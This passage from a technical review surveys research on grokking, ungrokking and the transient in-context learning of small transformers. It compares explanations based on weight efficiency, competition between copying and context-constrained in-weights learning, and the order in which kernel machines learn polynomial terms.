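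Random labels are an imperfect stand-in for ordinary memorization. In real addition, $a+b$ and $b+a$ have the same answer, so a network can store one entry for both. Fully random labels prevent this, so memorizing them may take more weight than memorizing the real answers does during grokking.

Varma and colleagues also followed both circuits through an ordinary grokking run. They took the sine and cosine part of the logits as the generalizing circuit's contribution and counted the rest as memorization. This split is rough and tends to count some of the memorizing circuit's contribution as generalization. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the norm peaked. From then until step 1,500, both contributions grew while the norm fell, so the network was becoming more efficient even before one circuit replaced the other. By step 1,500, the generalizing contribution had overtaken the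 memorizing one. Test loss began to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000.

The theory predicts that a network that has grokked should ungrok, going back to memorizing, once its dataset falls well below the critical size. When Varma and colleagues varied the size of the reduced dataset, they found a sharp threshold between near-perfect and near-zero final test accuracy. The curves for different weight decay strengths almost coincided, as predicted.

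Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new data, doesn't account for all of this. The network trained only on a subset of its original examples, and forgetting alone doesn't explain why the threshold is sharp or why it doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred on several other modular-arithmetic and permutation tasks, and in most cases the threshold again did not depend on weight decay.

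Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for the theory because learning speed can't explain it. If the rule is hard to find, that could explain why grokking happens late, but not why a network that has already learned the rule would lose it.

**Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and the theory allows two outcomes. If $\kappa$ is below 2, the circuits share the weight and test accuracy should settle at an intermediate level, but if $\kappa$ is 2 or more, one circuit gets all the weight. Varma and colleagues looked for the mixed outcome by training ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended with clearly partial generalization. In one run, final test accuracy was 83%.

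Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. In a run with 1,532 examples, or 12% of the table, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suggest that the network had found a more efficient generalizing circuit that took longer to learn. They also guess that many of the roughly six runs that generalized only partly would have generalized fully with more training.

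Six runs in 200 show that semi-grokking can happen, but they are weak support for the theory, because finding none would not have refuted it. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of several widths on the same task and found partial generalization over a much wider range, spanning about 1,000 training examples at each width. But most of their figures are averages over 11 seeds, and an average of 50% could also come from some runs that generalized and others that did not. They do show a single run that levels off partway.

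### How firm is the critical dataset size?

The critical size depends on the network as well as the task. Huang and colleagues found that networks of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples for near-perfect test accuracy, and networks of width 32 needed about 4,000. Wider networks may have a lower critical size, or they may generalize sooner and so finish within the training budget.

The outcome also depends on where training starts. Varma and colleagues reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples when they started from random weights, but with only 800 to 1,000 when they started from a network that had already grokked. If efficiency alone determined where training ends, the starting point shouldn't matter. On small datasets, the networks that started from the grokked solution also reached a lower training loss, so the randomly initialized ones had apparently not found the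 best solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

The time to grok rises rapidly as the dataset shrinks, so when a network hasn't generalized, the dataset may be below the critical size or the network may need more steps. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) place the threshold for modular addition at about 25% of the table. With 20%, their networks failed to generalize in 30,000 steps. When they trained a network partly on the output probabilities of another network that had grokked addition with a different modulus, it generalized quickly on the same 20%.

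They present this as grokking below the critical dataset size, but Varma and colleagues' run with 12% of the table also generalized, after about 18 million epochs. The 25% threshold therefore seems to reflect what a network can learn in a limited time. The teacher network shortens that time, but this doesn't show that memorizing was the more efficient solution at 20%. The networks with a teacher also generalized without weight decay and while their norm rose, which challenges the efficiency view more directly.

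### In-context learning in the same model

Varma and colleagues extend the theory to in-context learning in a short passage on related work. They describe in-context learning by induction heads as a generalizing algorithm, and suggest that weight decay favours it when the dataset is large enough. They ran no experiments on this themselves, but cite a then-unpublished finding by Singh and colleagues that regularization keeps in-context learning from fading.

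The toy model carries over to the Omniglot task with little change. A circuit that copies labels from the context replaces the generalizing table, and a circuit that recalls labels from the weights replaces the memorizing table. On a training sequence both circuits raise the logit of the same label, so the training loss again depends only on the sum of their weights. Weight decay divides that sum between the circuits according to how large each one's parameters must be to produce a given logit.

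The counterpart of dataset size is the number of classes, because the in-weights circuit has to store more as that number grows, and perhaps also as the drawings in each class become more varied. It can't be the number of sequences, because they all draw on the same 1,600 associations between characters and labels. Copying needs no additional weights for a new label, although the network must still be able to tell the characters apart. There should then be a critical number of classes above which copying needs less weight than storing the associations. In tasks where the network learns a set of rules instead of labels, the counterpart is the number of distinct rules, or task diversity.

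Combined with the order of learning, this gives four possible outcomes under weight decay:

| | Copying is cheaper (many classes) | Stored labels are cheaper (few classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Network learns to copy first | In-context learning appears early and lasts | In-context learning appears early and fades |
| Network stores labels first | In-context learning appears late and takes over, as in grokking | Stored labels remain dominant |

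The persistence of in-context learning under an L2 penalty fits the top-left cell. The top-right cell is a prediction that distinguishes the theory from the simpler claim that weight decay protects in-context learning. With few enough classes, weight decay should itself help replace copying with stored labels, because it favours whichever solution needs less weight, whether or not that solution works on new items.

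Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in a much simpler model in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They studied a linear classifier in which the weight on input $k$ is $u_k^2 - v_k^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are the trained parameters. Because weight decay penalizes the squares of $u$ and $v$, the total penalty comes to the sum of the absolute weights, and the solutions with the smallest penalty rely on few inputs. Starting from large values, the classifier first spreads its weight over many inputs. Lyu and colleagues prove that it leaves this early solution abruptly, after a time of about $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength and $\alpha$ here is the scale of the starting values.

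The data determine whether this switch helps. When the labels depended on 3 of 100,000 inputs, test accuracy rose long after training accuracy, as in grokking. When the labels depended on a mixture of all the inputs, the early solution was the right one, and test accuracy reached 100% but later fell to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking. Weight decay pushed towards the same kind of solution in both experiments.

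In the toy model, copying can become weaker than stored labels without in-context accuracy falling to chance. Suppose that stored labels are more efficient and end up with a weight of 8, while copying keeps a weight of 2. The network would then give the stored label on the flipped test, but it would still pass the ordinary in-context test, which compares only the labels 0 and 1. For accuracy on that test to return to chance, copying has to disappear almost entirely. In the model this happens only if $\kappa$ is close to 2 or higher, or if the difference in efficiency is very large.

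### What the theory leaves open without weight decay

In-context learning also fades in the baseline Omniglot runs, which had no weight decay or L2 penalty, and the toy model does not explain why. With $\alpha = 0$, the loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so gradient descent raises both and lowers neither. Stored labels could still overtake copying on the flipped test by growing faster, but accuracy on the ordinary in-context test should not fall. Since it does fall, something other than weight decay must be weakening the copying circuit or interfering with it.

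The gentler decline with more classes is in the direction the efficiency view predicts, and Singh and colleagues compare it with the effect of dataset size in grokking. But those runs had no weight decay either, so the gentler decline can't be due to decay favouring the circuit that needs less weight.

Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking has a similar gap, because grokking can occur without weight decay. They call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, which they consider incomplete but not wrong. They speculate that at least one other effect favours generalizing circuits. Their main candidate is implicit regularization, the tendency of gradient descent to reach some solutions rather than others even when the loss contains no penalty. If the speed of the switch depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay, grokking should take longer as weight decay gets weaker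 but should still occur without it.

This reply has some support. In networks like those in the toy model's cost rule, gradient descent without decay gradually moves towards solutions with a large margin relative to their norm, the same solutions that weight decay favours. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 without decay, and it eventually generalized, but extremely slowly. They increased the learning rate as the loss fell and measured time as the sum of all the learning rates. Test accuracy climbed from near 0 to 100% as this sum went from $10^{100}$ to $10^{10{,}000}$. With weight decay, the same kind of network switched to generalizing after about ten million ordinary steps. The best-known grokking run took under a million steps with Adam and no decay, so an effect this slow is unlikely to be the main cause there.

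The reply creates a new difficulty when applied to in-context learning. The theory can explain why an L2 penalty preserves in-context learning with 1,600 classes only if copying is the solution that needs less weight. If training without the penalty also implicitly favours circuits that need less weight, it should favour copying in the baseline runs too, yet those networks lose copying. The implicit pressure must either be too weak to matter there or favour something other than a small norm. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that norm is only one of the constraints on training, and mention limited room in the network's activations and interference between circuits as others.

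The theorem also ignores any difference in how well the circuits fit the training data, because it assumes that their logits there are identical. Huang and colleagues show that this difference can matter. They gave a network of width 8 a set of 3,000 additions, more than it could memorize. In some runs it memorized part of the set and then began to generalize, and its training accuracy improved along with its test accuracy. The norm typically rises in such runs, whereas it falls in grokking. They conclude that the cross-entropy loss itself drives the change, because the network can get the remaining training examples right only by learning the general rule. A similar advantage in fit could make a transformer lose in-context learning without weight decay, if stored labels gave it a lower training loss than copying does.

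## The competition view: in-context learning loses to a strategy that fits better

The efficiency view doesn't explain the baseline Omniglot runs, in which in-context learning fades without any weight decay. We still need to know what copying does worse than recalling labels from the weights, and why the network loses copying when it could keep both. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that copying never identifies its match with full certainty, and that the two strategies compete for room in the network. Two years later, an overlapping team analyzed a smaller network and found a somewhat stranger explanation.

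### The imperfect match

An induction head finds the earlier item that matches the query and copies the label that followed it. To find the match, it scores every earlier position and turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax. These weights add up to one and are never exactly zero, so some attention always goes to the wrong label. Recalling a label stored in the model's parameters does not require finding a match. Singh and colleagues conjectured that the cross-entropy loss therefore keeps favoring solutions that rely less on the context, even when both strategies answer every sequence correctly. They left testing this to later work.

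Suppose a context has two pairs, rho 17 and beth 803, the query is rho, and an induction head puts 90% of its attention on 17 and 10% on 803. If the head copies each label with strength $c$, the logits are $0.9c$ for 17 and $0.1c$ for 803, a margin of $0.8c$. A circuit that recalls 17 from the weights with the same strength gives 17 a logit of $c$ and 803 a logit of 0. If we ignore all other labels, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.8c})$ for copying and $\log(1+e^{-c})$ for recall.

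| Strength $c$ | Loss with copying | Loss with recall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.0067 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.00034 | 0.000045 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 0.00000011 | 0.0000000021 | 55 |

Both losses shrink as the circuits get stronger, but recall's loss is lower by a growing factor. The absolute difference becomes tiny, though Adam partly compensates by rescaling the updates.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. A copying circuit with 90% attention can reach the same margin as recall by being 25% stronger, since $0.8 \times 6.25 = 5$. It could also sharpen its attention. Both changes need larger weights, but nothing penalizes these without weight decay, so a match that is equally imperfect on every sequence puts the copying circuit at only a slight disadvantage.

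The handicap is more serious if the match is good on some sequences and poor on others. The context may contain only a different drawing of the query's character, and a badly drawn rho may look a lot like beth. Suppose that on one sequence in ten the head puts 60% of its attention on the right label. At $c = 5$ the loss on that sequence is 0.31, which raises the average over all ten to 0.048, about seven times the loss with recall. The circuit would have to be five times as strong to reach a margin of 5 on the hard sequence. On any sequence where attention favours the wrong label, extra strength increases the loss.

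An earlier result from Singh and colleagues fits this version of the argument. In-context learning declined more steeply when each character had more drawings, and that variety should make matching harder. But it should also make the labels harder to memorize, so the result is only suggestive.

### Competition for room

A poorer fit explains why the network would learn to recall labels, but not why it would lose the ability to copy them. To explain that, Singh and colleagues looked at the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. The length of this vector is the embedding size. If copying and recall both need space in the vector, a larger embedding size should let them coexist for longer.

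Larger embedding sizes did give in-context learning a higher peak and a gentler decline. Adding layers, which doesn't widen the stream, had no such effect. But wider networks might be better at in-context learning even without a competing strategy. To check, Singh and colleagues trained networks of different widths on data that only one strategy could solve. The ICL-only sequences had the form of the in-context test, and the IWL-only sequences had the form of the in-weights test.

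Greater width consistently helped networks trained on IWL-only data, but not those trained on ICL-only data. Singh and colleagues conclude that in-context learning lasts longer in wide networks because it competes less with in-weights learning. The controls make this more likely, since helping in-weights learning alone would be expected to end copying sooner. Runs with weight decay on only some parts of the network also support this conclusion. However, the ICL-only sequences use just two labels, while ordinary training uses 1,600. Copying one of 1,600 labels may need more width than copying one of two, in which case the control would understate how much width directly helps copying.

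The strategies may also compete over what the vectors represent. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) compares how networks represent the same query image when matching images in the context are labeled 0, when they are labeled 1, and when the context has no matching images. It associates in-weights learning with vectors that cluster by character, and in-context learning with vectors that cluster by the label in the context. The paper also speculates that a larger image network makes each image vector informative enough to solve the task alone, so the transformer does not use the context. If so, whether extra capacity helps or harms in-context learning depends on where in the network it is.

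### The strategy that replaces copying

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. The network had an embedding size of 64 and no feed-forward layers (MLPs), which a standard transformer places between its attention layers. It learned from 12,800 Omniglot classes with 20 drawings each, which a frozen image network converted into vectors. Each sequence had two image-label pairs and a query, and one pair always showed the query's character with its usual label.

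They used four tests. With rho as the query and 17 as its trained label, examples look like this:

| Test | Pairs in the context | Answer by copying | Answer from stored associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | rho 0, beth 1 | 0 | No stored association with 0 or 1 |
| In-weights | ka 44, beth 803 | No match to copy | 17, though it is not in the context |
| Hybrid | ka 17, beth 803 | No match to copy | 17 |
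| Flipped | rho 803, beth 17 | 803 | 17 |

On every test except the in-weights one, they compared only the logits of the two labels in the context, so random guessing would be right half the time. The hybrid test is a shorter version of the earlier check in which Singh and colleagues attached the correct label to the wrong character.

From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network had both copying and a second strategy. At first it mostly copied on the flipped test. Its accuracy on that test then fell through 50% to zero, where it always gave the trained label. Accuracy on the hybrid test rose to 98.7%. But on the in-weights test, the network scored only 0.08%, even after a run 16 times as long. Guessing among 12,800 labels would give about 0.008%.

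So the network ended with a hybrid rather than pure recall, which Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The network picks the label in the context that its weights associate with the query, whichever characters the labels appear next to. If the right label is not in the context, the network almost always fails.

CIWL requires much less precise memory than recall does. A network whose stored associations rank the correct label 100th among the 12,800 would fail the in-weights test, but it would still rank that label above a randomly chosen alternative about 99% of the time. In training, it only ever has to choose between the correct label and one such alternative.

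This also changes the comparison with grokking. A network that has memorized part of an addition table maps each pair of numbers to its answer and has no list of candidates to choose from. Once the Omniglot network loses in-context learning, it can no longer learn a new pairing, but it keeps much of the mechanism and still searches the context for a label to copy.

### One layer stays and the other changes its role

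That mechanism is in the second layer. By the end of training, the heads in that layer attend from the query to the label paired with it in training, then copy that label to the output. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues confirmed the copying step by setting how each head, one at a time, divided its attention between the two labels. The network's answers followed the division almost perfectly.

The heads in the first layer have almost no direct effect on the output. Cutting that path lowered accuracy on the hybrid test only from 98.7% to 98.5%. But the second layer depends heavily on the first layer's output. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one, then copies value vectors in proportion to the match. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys reduced accuracy to 57.5%, and removing its contribution to the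 values reduced it to 59.3%. Removing its contribution to the queries reduced accuracy only to 95.4%.

This dependence is odd, because a one-layer transformer learned CIWL equally well from the same data, without ever showing in-context learning. In-context learning by induction heads needs two layers, which suggested that the two strategies might share parts.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues combined weights from different points in the same training run. They first gave every saved version of the network the second layer and output layer from the end of training. After the initial flat stretch, these combined networks copied labels or used CIWL at the same points in training as the originals, even though their second layer came from a network that used CIWL. The team then fixed the embedding and first layer at one point in training and took the remaining weights from later versions. The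 network's behaviour stayed almost as it was at that point. The switch therefore takes place in the embedding and first layer, and both strategies use the second layer.

The attention patterns suggest how this works. While the network copies, some first-layer heads attend from each label to the character just before it, as in the mechanism Olsson and colleagues describe. Later, these heads attend from each label to itself. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues believe, but could not directly verify, that the heads then convert the label into something like a typical image of the matching character.

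If they are right, the second layer works the same way throughout. Given the query rho, it attends to a label position that carries information about rho. In the sequence rho 17, beth 803, both versions of the first layer put that information at 17. In the flipped sequence rho 803, beth 17, the copying version puts it at 803 because rho comes just before 803, while the CIWL version puts it at 17 because the weights associate 17 with rho.

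The first layer is also where the strategies compete. Each head's attention weights add up to one, so a head that attends more to the label itself has to attend less to the preceding character.

### Why in-context learning appears at all

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that CIWL helps in-context learning to appear, even though CIWL eventually replaces it. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition".

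They first trained a network on ICL-only data, with labels assigned afresh in each sequence. Copying is the only useful strategy there, yet the network struggled to learn it. The loss stayed for a long time near $\log 2$ (about 0.69), the loss of a network that guesses between the two labels in the context. On the ordinary data, where CIWL also works, in-context learning had emerged quickly. The team then gave a new network the second layer and output weights from the end of an ordinary run and kept those weights fixed. This network quickly learned to copy on the ICL-only data.

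But the borrowed layer came from a network that had once used copying, so it might have carried over something from that stage. To rule this out, they trained a network on sequences like those of the hybrid test, which CIWL can solve and copying cannot. They then borrowed its second layer at different points in training. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences helped a new network learn to copy, while earlier and later ones did not. A half-formed CIWL circuit is useful for copying, but too much training on CIWL alone makes it too specialized to help.

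In the ordinary task too, whether in-context learning appears depends on how far CIWL has developed. When the team switched CIWL-trained networks to ordinary data, those switched early still showed a temporary rise in in-context learning, but those switched after CIWL had fully formed kept using it and never learned to copy. This may explain why in-context learning doesn't appear on some datasets. For example, it never emerged with 1,600 classes and only five drawings per class, presumably because the network stored the associations too fast.

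CIWL can develop without in-context learning. When Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues stopped first-layer heads from attending to the previous item, copying never appeared, but CIWL developed at much the same pace. Copying doesn't depend on lucky initial weights. In their main run, three first-layer heads attended to the preceding character. Disabling those three from the start of a new run only slightly delayed in-context learning, so other heads must have taken over.

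### A minimal model of the race

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues condensed this account into a model with four vectors, trained by gradient descent on the loss

$$L = \left(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\right)\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

The starred vectors are fixed targets. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others. A product of three vectors matches its target only if all three are right, just as a circuit works only if all its parts do.

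The vector $a$ stands for the first layer's role in copying, $d$ for its role in CIWL, and $b$ and $c$ for the parts that both strategies share. The bracket holds the error of the copying strategy plus a constant $\mu$, and is multiplied by the error of CIWL. If $\mu$ is zero, perfecting either strategy brings this part of the loss to zero, but if $\mu$ is positive, perfect copying leaves some loss that only CIWL can remove. The last term represents the competition in the first layer by penalizing having both $a$ and $d$. Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of that competition and is unrelated to weight decay.

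The dynamics are easier to follow if we assume that $b$ and $c$ are already correct and treat $a$ and $d$ as single numbers with a target of 1. With $\mu = \alpha = 0.1$, the values in the original simulation, the loss becomes

$$L = \left((1-a)^2 + 0.1\right)(1-d)^2 + 0.1\,a^2d^2$$

| Stage | $a$ (copying) | $d$ (CIWL) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy learned | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Copying learned | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
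| CIWL growing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Copying fading | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Only CIWL left | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The loss falls at every stage, including the one where copying fades. Copying fades only if the model has both constants. Without $\mu$, CIWL can't fit better than copying, because the loss is already zero once the model has learned to copy, so nothing drives $d$ to grow. Without $\alpha$, the two strategies don't compete, so $d$ grows to 1 while $a$ stays at 1, and the model keeps both.

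In the full simulation, $d$ is slower to learn than $a$, $b$ and $c$ because it has 160 entries and they have 20 each. Copying rose and fell in largely the same way across 12 random starts, except that some runs stayed on the initial plateau.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues built both properties into the model, so it can't prove that transformers have either. In the simulation, CIWL gets slightly worse just as copying is almost learned, and then improves again. This led them to recheck the transformer's loss on the hybrid test, where they found a similar bump that they had not been looking for. They don't fully understand its cause.

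### When the drawings match exactly

The model also suggests how to make in-context learning last. With $\mu$ set to zero, copying emerged first in the simulation and stayed. To get the same result in a transformer, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues needed data on which copying fits as well as CIWL does. Copying had fit worse because it has to match the query to a different drawing each time, whereas CIWL matches it to a label that is always the same. They therefore made the matching character in the context the same drawing as the query. Each class still had 20 drawings, so the associations were no easier to store.

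In-context learning then persisted, with accuracy on the flipped test rising towards 100% and staying there. The team repeated the experiment with the 12-layer network and eight-pair sequences of the 2023 study, making all three matching drawings identical to the query. In-context learning again showed no sign of decline. This evidence is weaker, because in-context learning had not fully faded in the larger network's comparison run either.

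This result changes the imperfect-match argument, because soft attention alone can't explain why copying loses. Attention is just as soft when the drawings are identical, and CIWL uses soft attention too. At the end of ordinary training, the second-layer heads put on average only about 80% of their attention on the right label. The variation between drawings seems to matter more, as in the example where one sequence in ten has a poor match.

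This remedy may preserve a narrower ability than the one that faded. If the query drawing is always in the context, the network can succeed by finding an identical image, without recognizing that two different drawings show the same character. The training losses also support the explanation only indirectly. A direct test would compare the lowest loss each strategy can reach on ordinary sequences, but neither study reports this comparison.

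### What better fit explains that weight norm does not

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained with Adam and report no runs with weight decay. In their experiment, exact matching reversed the outcome without changing what the network had to store for CIWL. An explanation based only on how much weight the stored associations need would not have predicted this reversal.

A defender of the efficiency view could reply that exact matching also lets copying work with smaller weights. In the two-label example, a head with 90% attention needed a strength of 6.25 to do what recall did with 5, and stronger copying generally takes larger weights. A better match reduces the strength needed, so the experiment improves both fit and norm for copying and doesn't by itself separate their effects.

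The runs with an L2 penalty greatly strengthen the case against norm alone as the explanation. They suggest that copying needs less weight than its replacement on ordinary drawings, so the replacement must have some other advantage, most likely a better fit to the training data.

The two views can be combined. A network trained with an L2 penalty minimizes the training loss plus the penalty. CIWL has a lower training loss but a larger penalty than copying, so CIWL should replace copying when the penalty is weak, and copying should persist when it is stronger. Varma and colleagues' theorem does not allow for such a threshold, because it assumes that the circuits fit the training data equally well. Applying the theorem here would also count the shared second layer twice.

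### Competition in other networks

The competition view predates the two-layer experiments. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) describes in-context learning as a mixture of competing algorithms and uses this to explain transience. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model with a gate that chooses between an in-context predictor and an in-weights one. It identifies properties of the data that make in-context learning emerge and eventually disappear. Transformers trained on data with these properties behaved like the simplified model.

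*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) shows the competing parts in the weights. It splits the weights of a two-layer transformer with one head per layer into a sum of interpretable components. Learning concentrates on four of these. Three together carry out in-context learning, and the fourth links each token to a memorized partner.

A network can sometimes keep both in-context and in-weights learning despite the competition between them. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the usual rise and decline of in-context learning on Omniglot, then compares ordinary networks with two alternatives of the same effective depth. A looped network runs the same layers several times, and a grown one starts shallow and gains layers during training. Both favoured in-context learning more than the ordinary network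 did. Looping could weaken in-weights learning, as expected if the two compete, but the grown network seemed to keep both abilities from its shallow stage.

It is also unclear how often networks end up with CIWL. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues got similar results in their main setting after adding MLPs to the two-layer network, but with few classes and few drawings, the networks with MLPs learned considerably more pure recall. With 12,800 classes and five drawings each, in-context learning faded and then came back, so the team could not tell which strategy the network would end up with.

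The layer-by-layer account can't apply to the one-layer transformer in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, which has no second layer to share. Something else must help the general solution appear first in that model.

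## The learning-order view: generalization as a stage on the way to memorization

The layer-by-layer account of how CIWL replaces copying comes from one small transformer. A broader explanation is that the memorizing solution fits the training data best, but training reaches the general solution first because it is simpler or faster to learn. If so, in-context learning disappears when the network finishes fitting its training data, and no special cause is needed to explain the loss.

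### In-context linear regression

The clearest case is in-context linear regression, in the form that Raventós and colleagues introduced in 2023. A task is a linear rule, given by a vector $\beta$ of $d$ numbers. Each context contains $L$ examples of one task. An example pairs an input $x_i$, also $d$ numbers, with the output

$$y_i = \beta^\top x_i + \text{noise}$$

The network then gets one more input, $x_{L+1}$, and has to predict its output. Before training, the researchers draw $T$ tasks from a Gaussian distribution, and every training context uses one of these. $T$ is the task diversity. They test generalization on contexts from newly drawn tasks.

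In this setting we can write down the best possible predictor for each kind of context. For training contexts it is a weighted average over the training tasks:

$$f_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\,\beta^{(t)\top}x_{L+1}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t},\qquad p_t=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(y_i-\beta^{(t)\top}x_i\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. A training task gets a large weight $p_t$ if it fits the examples in the context well. For new tasks the best predictor is ridge regression, which fits a linear rule to the examples and shrinks it slightly towards zero:

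$$f_{\text{gen}} = x_{L+1}^\top\left(XX^\top+\epsilon^2 I\right)^{-1}X\,y$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs in the context, $y$ lists their outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose $d = 1$, so that each task is a slope, and there are two training tasks with slopes 1 and 3. The context has ten examples, all with an input of 1 and an output of 2.5, and the noise variance is 0.25. These examples are $e^{40}$ times more likely under slope 3 than under slope 1, so the memorizing predictor uses a slope of 3. Ridge regression uses 25/10.25, or about 2.44, which is much closer to the true slope if the context came from a new task with slope 2.5. If the outputs had all been 3, as they could be for the training task with slope 3, the memorizing predictor would again use 3 and ridge regression would use about 2.93, so the memorizing predictor does better on a training task.

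Both predictors read the context. The memorizing one uses it to choose among stored tasks, so it resembles CIWL more than plain recall.

A network that fully minimized its training loss would learn the memorizing predictor and do badly on new tasks, so it is puzzling that networks generalize in this setting at all.

### One polynomial degree at a time

Turnbull and Simon (2026) propose in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorizing one. They show this for kernel machines, which are simple enough that we can calculate what they learn and when.

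A kernel machine compares a new context with each training context, using a fixed measure of similarity called the kernel, and predicts a weighted sum of these similarities. Each similarity is a fixed function of the new context, and training changes only the weights. Unlike a neural network, the machine can't develop new internal features.

It learns some of these functions from far fewer examples than others. Turnbull and Simon studied kernels that give the same result when all the data are rotated. These kernels pick up low-degree polynomials of the numbers in the context first and higher degrees later. The memorizing predictor breaks down into polynomial parts as follows:

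| Degree | Main ingredient | Statistic of the training tasks that sets it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_{L+1}$ | Mean | Applies the average training task |
| 3 | $y_i x_i$, combined with $x_{L+1}$ | Mean and covariance | Estimates the task from the context |
| 5 | Products of two such terms, $y_i x_i$ and $y_j x_j$ | Skewness (third order) | Pulls the estimate towards the training tasks |
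| 7 | Products of three such terms | Kurtosis (fourth order) | Pulls the estimate towards the training tasks |

The pattern continues upwards, and the even degrees contribute nothing.

The degree-three part is the one that generalizes. To see why, take $d = 1$ again and ignore the noise. Since $y_i = \beta x_i$, multiplying each output by its input gives $\beta x_i^2$, and the average over the context is $\beta$ times the average squared input. This recovers the slope whether or not it appeared in training. With degrees one and three in place, the prediction is approximately

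$$\hat f_3 \approx \hat\mu^\top x_{L+1} + \frac{d}{L+d+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i - \frac{L}{d}\hat\mu\right)^{\!\top} x_{L+1}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the mean training task. The machine starts from the average task and corrects it using the examples. On average, the correction covers a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the distance to the true task. With five-dimensional inputs, that is 54% for a context of seven examples and 94% for a hundred.

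Ridge regression has almost the same form. It is the best predictor when tasks come from a Gaussian distribution, whose mean and covariance describe it completely, so ridge regression has no terms that depend on skewness or kurtosis. A finite set of training tasks always has some of both by chance, and the memorizing predictor uses them to distinguish the training tasks. Removing the memorizing predictor's higher-degree terms leaves approximately ridge regression.

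### Three phases without circuits

Turnbull and Simon worked out the full learning curve for $d = 5$, $L = 7$ and $T = 16$. As the number of training contexts grows, the kernel machine goes through three phases:

1. It learns the degree-one part and applies the mean training task to every query.
2. It learns the degree-three part. Error on new tasks falls to its minimum, close to that of ridge regression.
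3. It learns the higher-degree parts, which pull its estimate towards the nearest training task. Error on new tasks rises to the level of the memorizing predictor.

Error on the training tasks falls throughout, much as the training loss in the Omniglot runs kept falling while in-context learning faded.

The calculated curve extends to $10^{12}$ contexts. The experiments matched it up to about 50,000, the most they covered, but the third phase lies beyond that range. To observe the third phase, Turnbull and Simon used random-feature networks, which are two-layer networks where only the output weights are trained and the first layer keeps its random starting values. With $d = 4$, $L = 5$ and $T = 8$, error on new tasks dropped below that of the memorizing predictor between about 100,000 and a million contexts. After roughly ten million, it rose again as the degree-five part grew.

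These networks were trained on new contexts at every step, so more training also meant more data. They therefore reproduce the rise and fall of in-context learning within a single run, even though a network with a frozen first layer can't form an induction head or any other new circuit. Training keeps adding terms to one function, with no second solution competing for room. The later terms reduce errors on the training tasks but cause errors on new ones. This explanation doesn't involve weight decay, so it could apply to runs like the Omniglot baseline.

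It also makes transience less like the reverse of grokking. The early solution in grokking overfits, because a network that has memorized half an addition table already answers its training examples correctly when it begins to grok. In linear regression, the early degree-three solution underfits, since it still makes errors on the training tasks that the memorizing predictor would avoid.

The calculation rests on several approximations. It treats all contexts as vectors of nearly the same length, so that the kernel depends only on the dot product of two contexts. It also assumes that the kernel gives each degree much less weight than the one below, which guarantees the order of learning. The simple formulas require contexts that are long compared with $d$, and the learning curves use a standard approximation that treats the polynomial parts as Gaussian variables. That approximation broke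 down at $d = 1$ but worked well otherwise. Turnbull and Simon found that the predicted parts agreed well with those of four actual kernels.

The main experiments also used a kernel designed for this task, without the even-degree terms, because ordinary kernels would have needed too much data. The results all concern linear tasks with Gaussian inputs. Turnbull and Simon believe that general solutions to other in-context tasks are also low-degree parts of memorizing ones, but they don't try to prove it. In particular, they don't analyse copying a label from a matching character.

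### Delaying memorization in transformers

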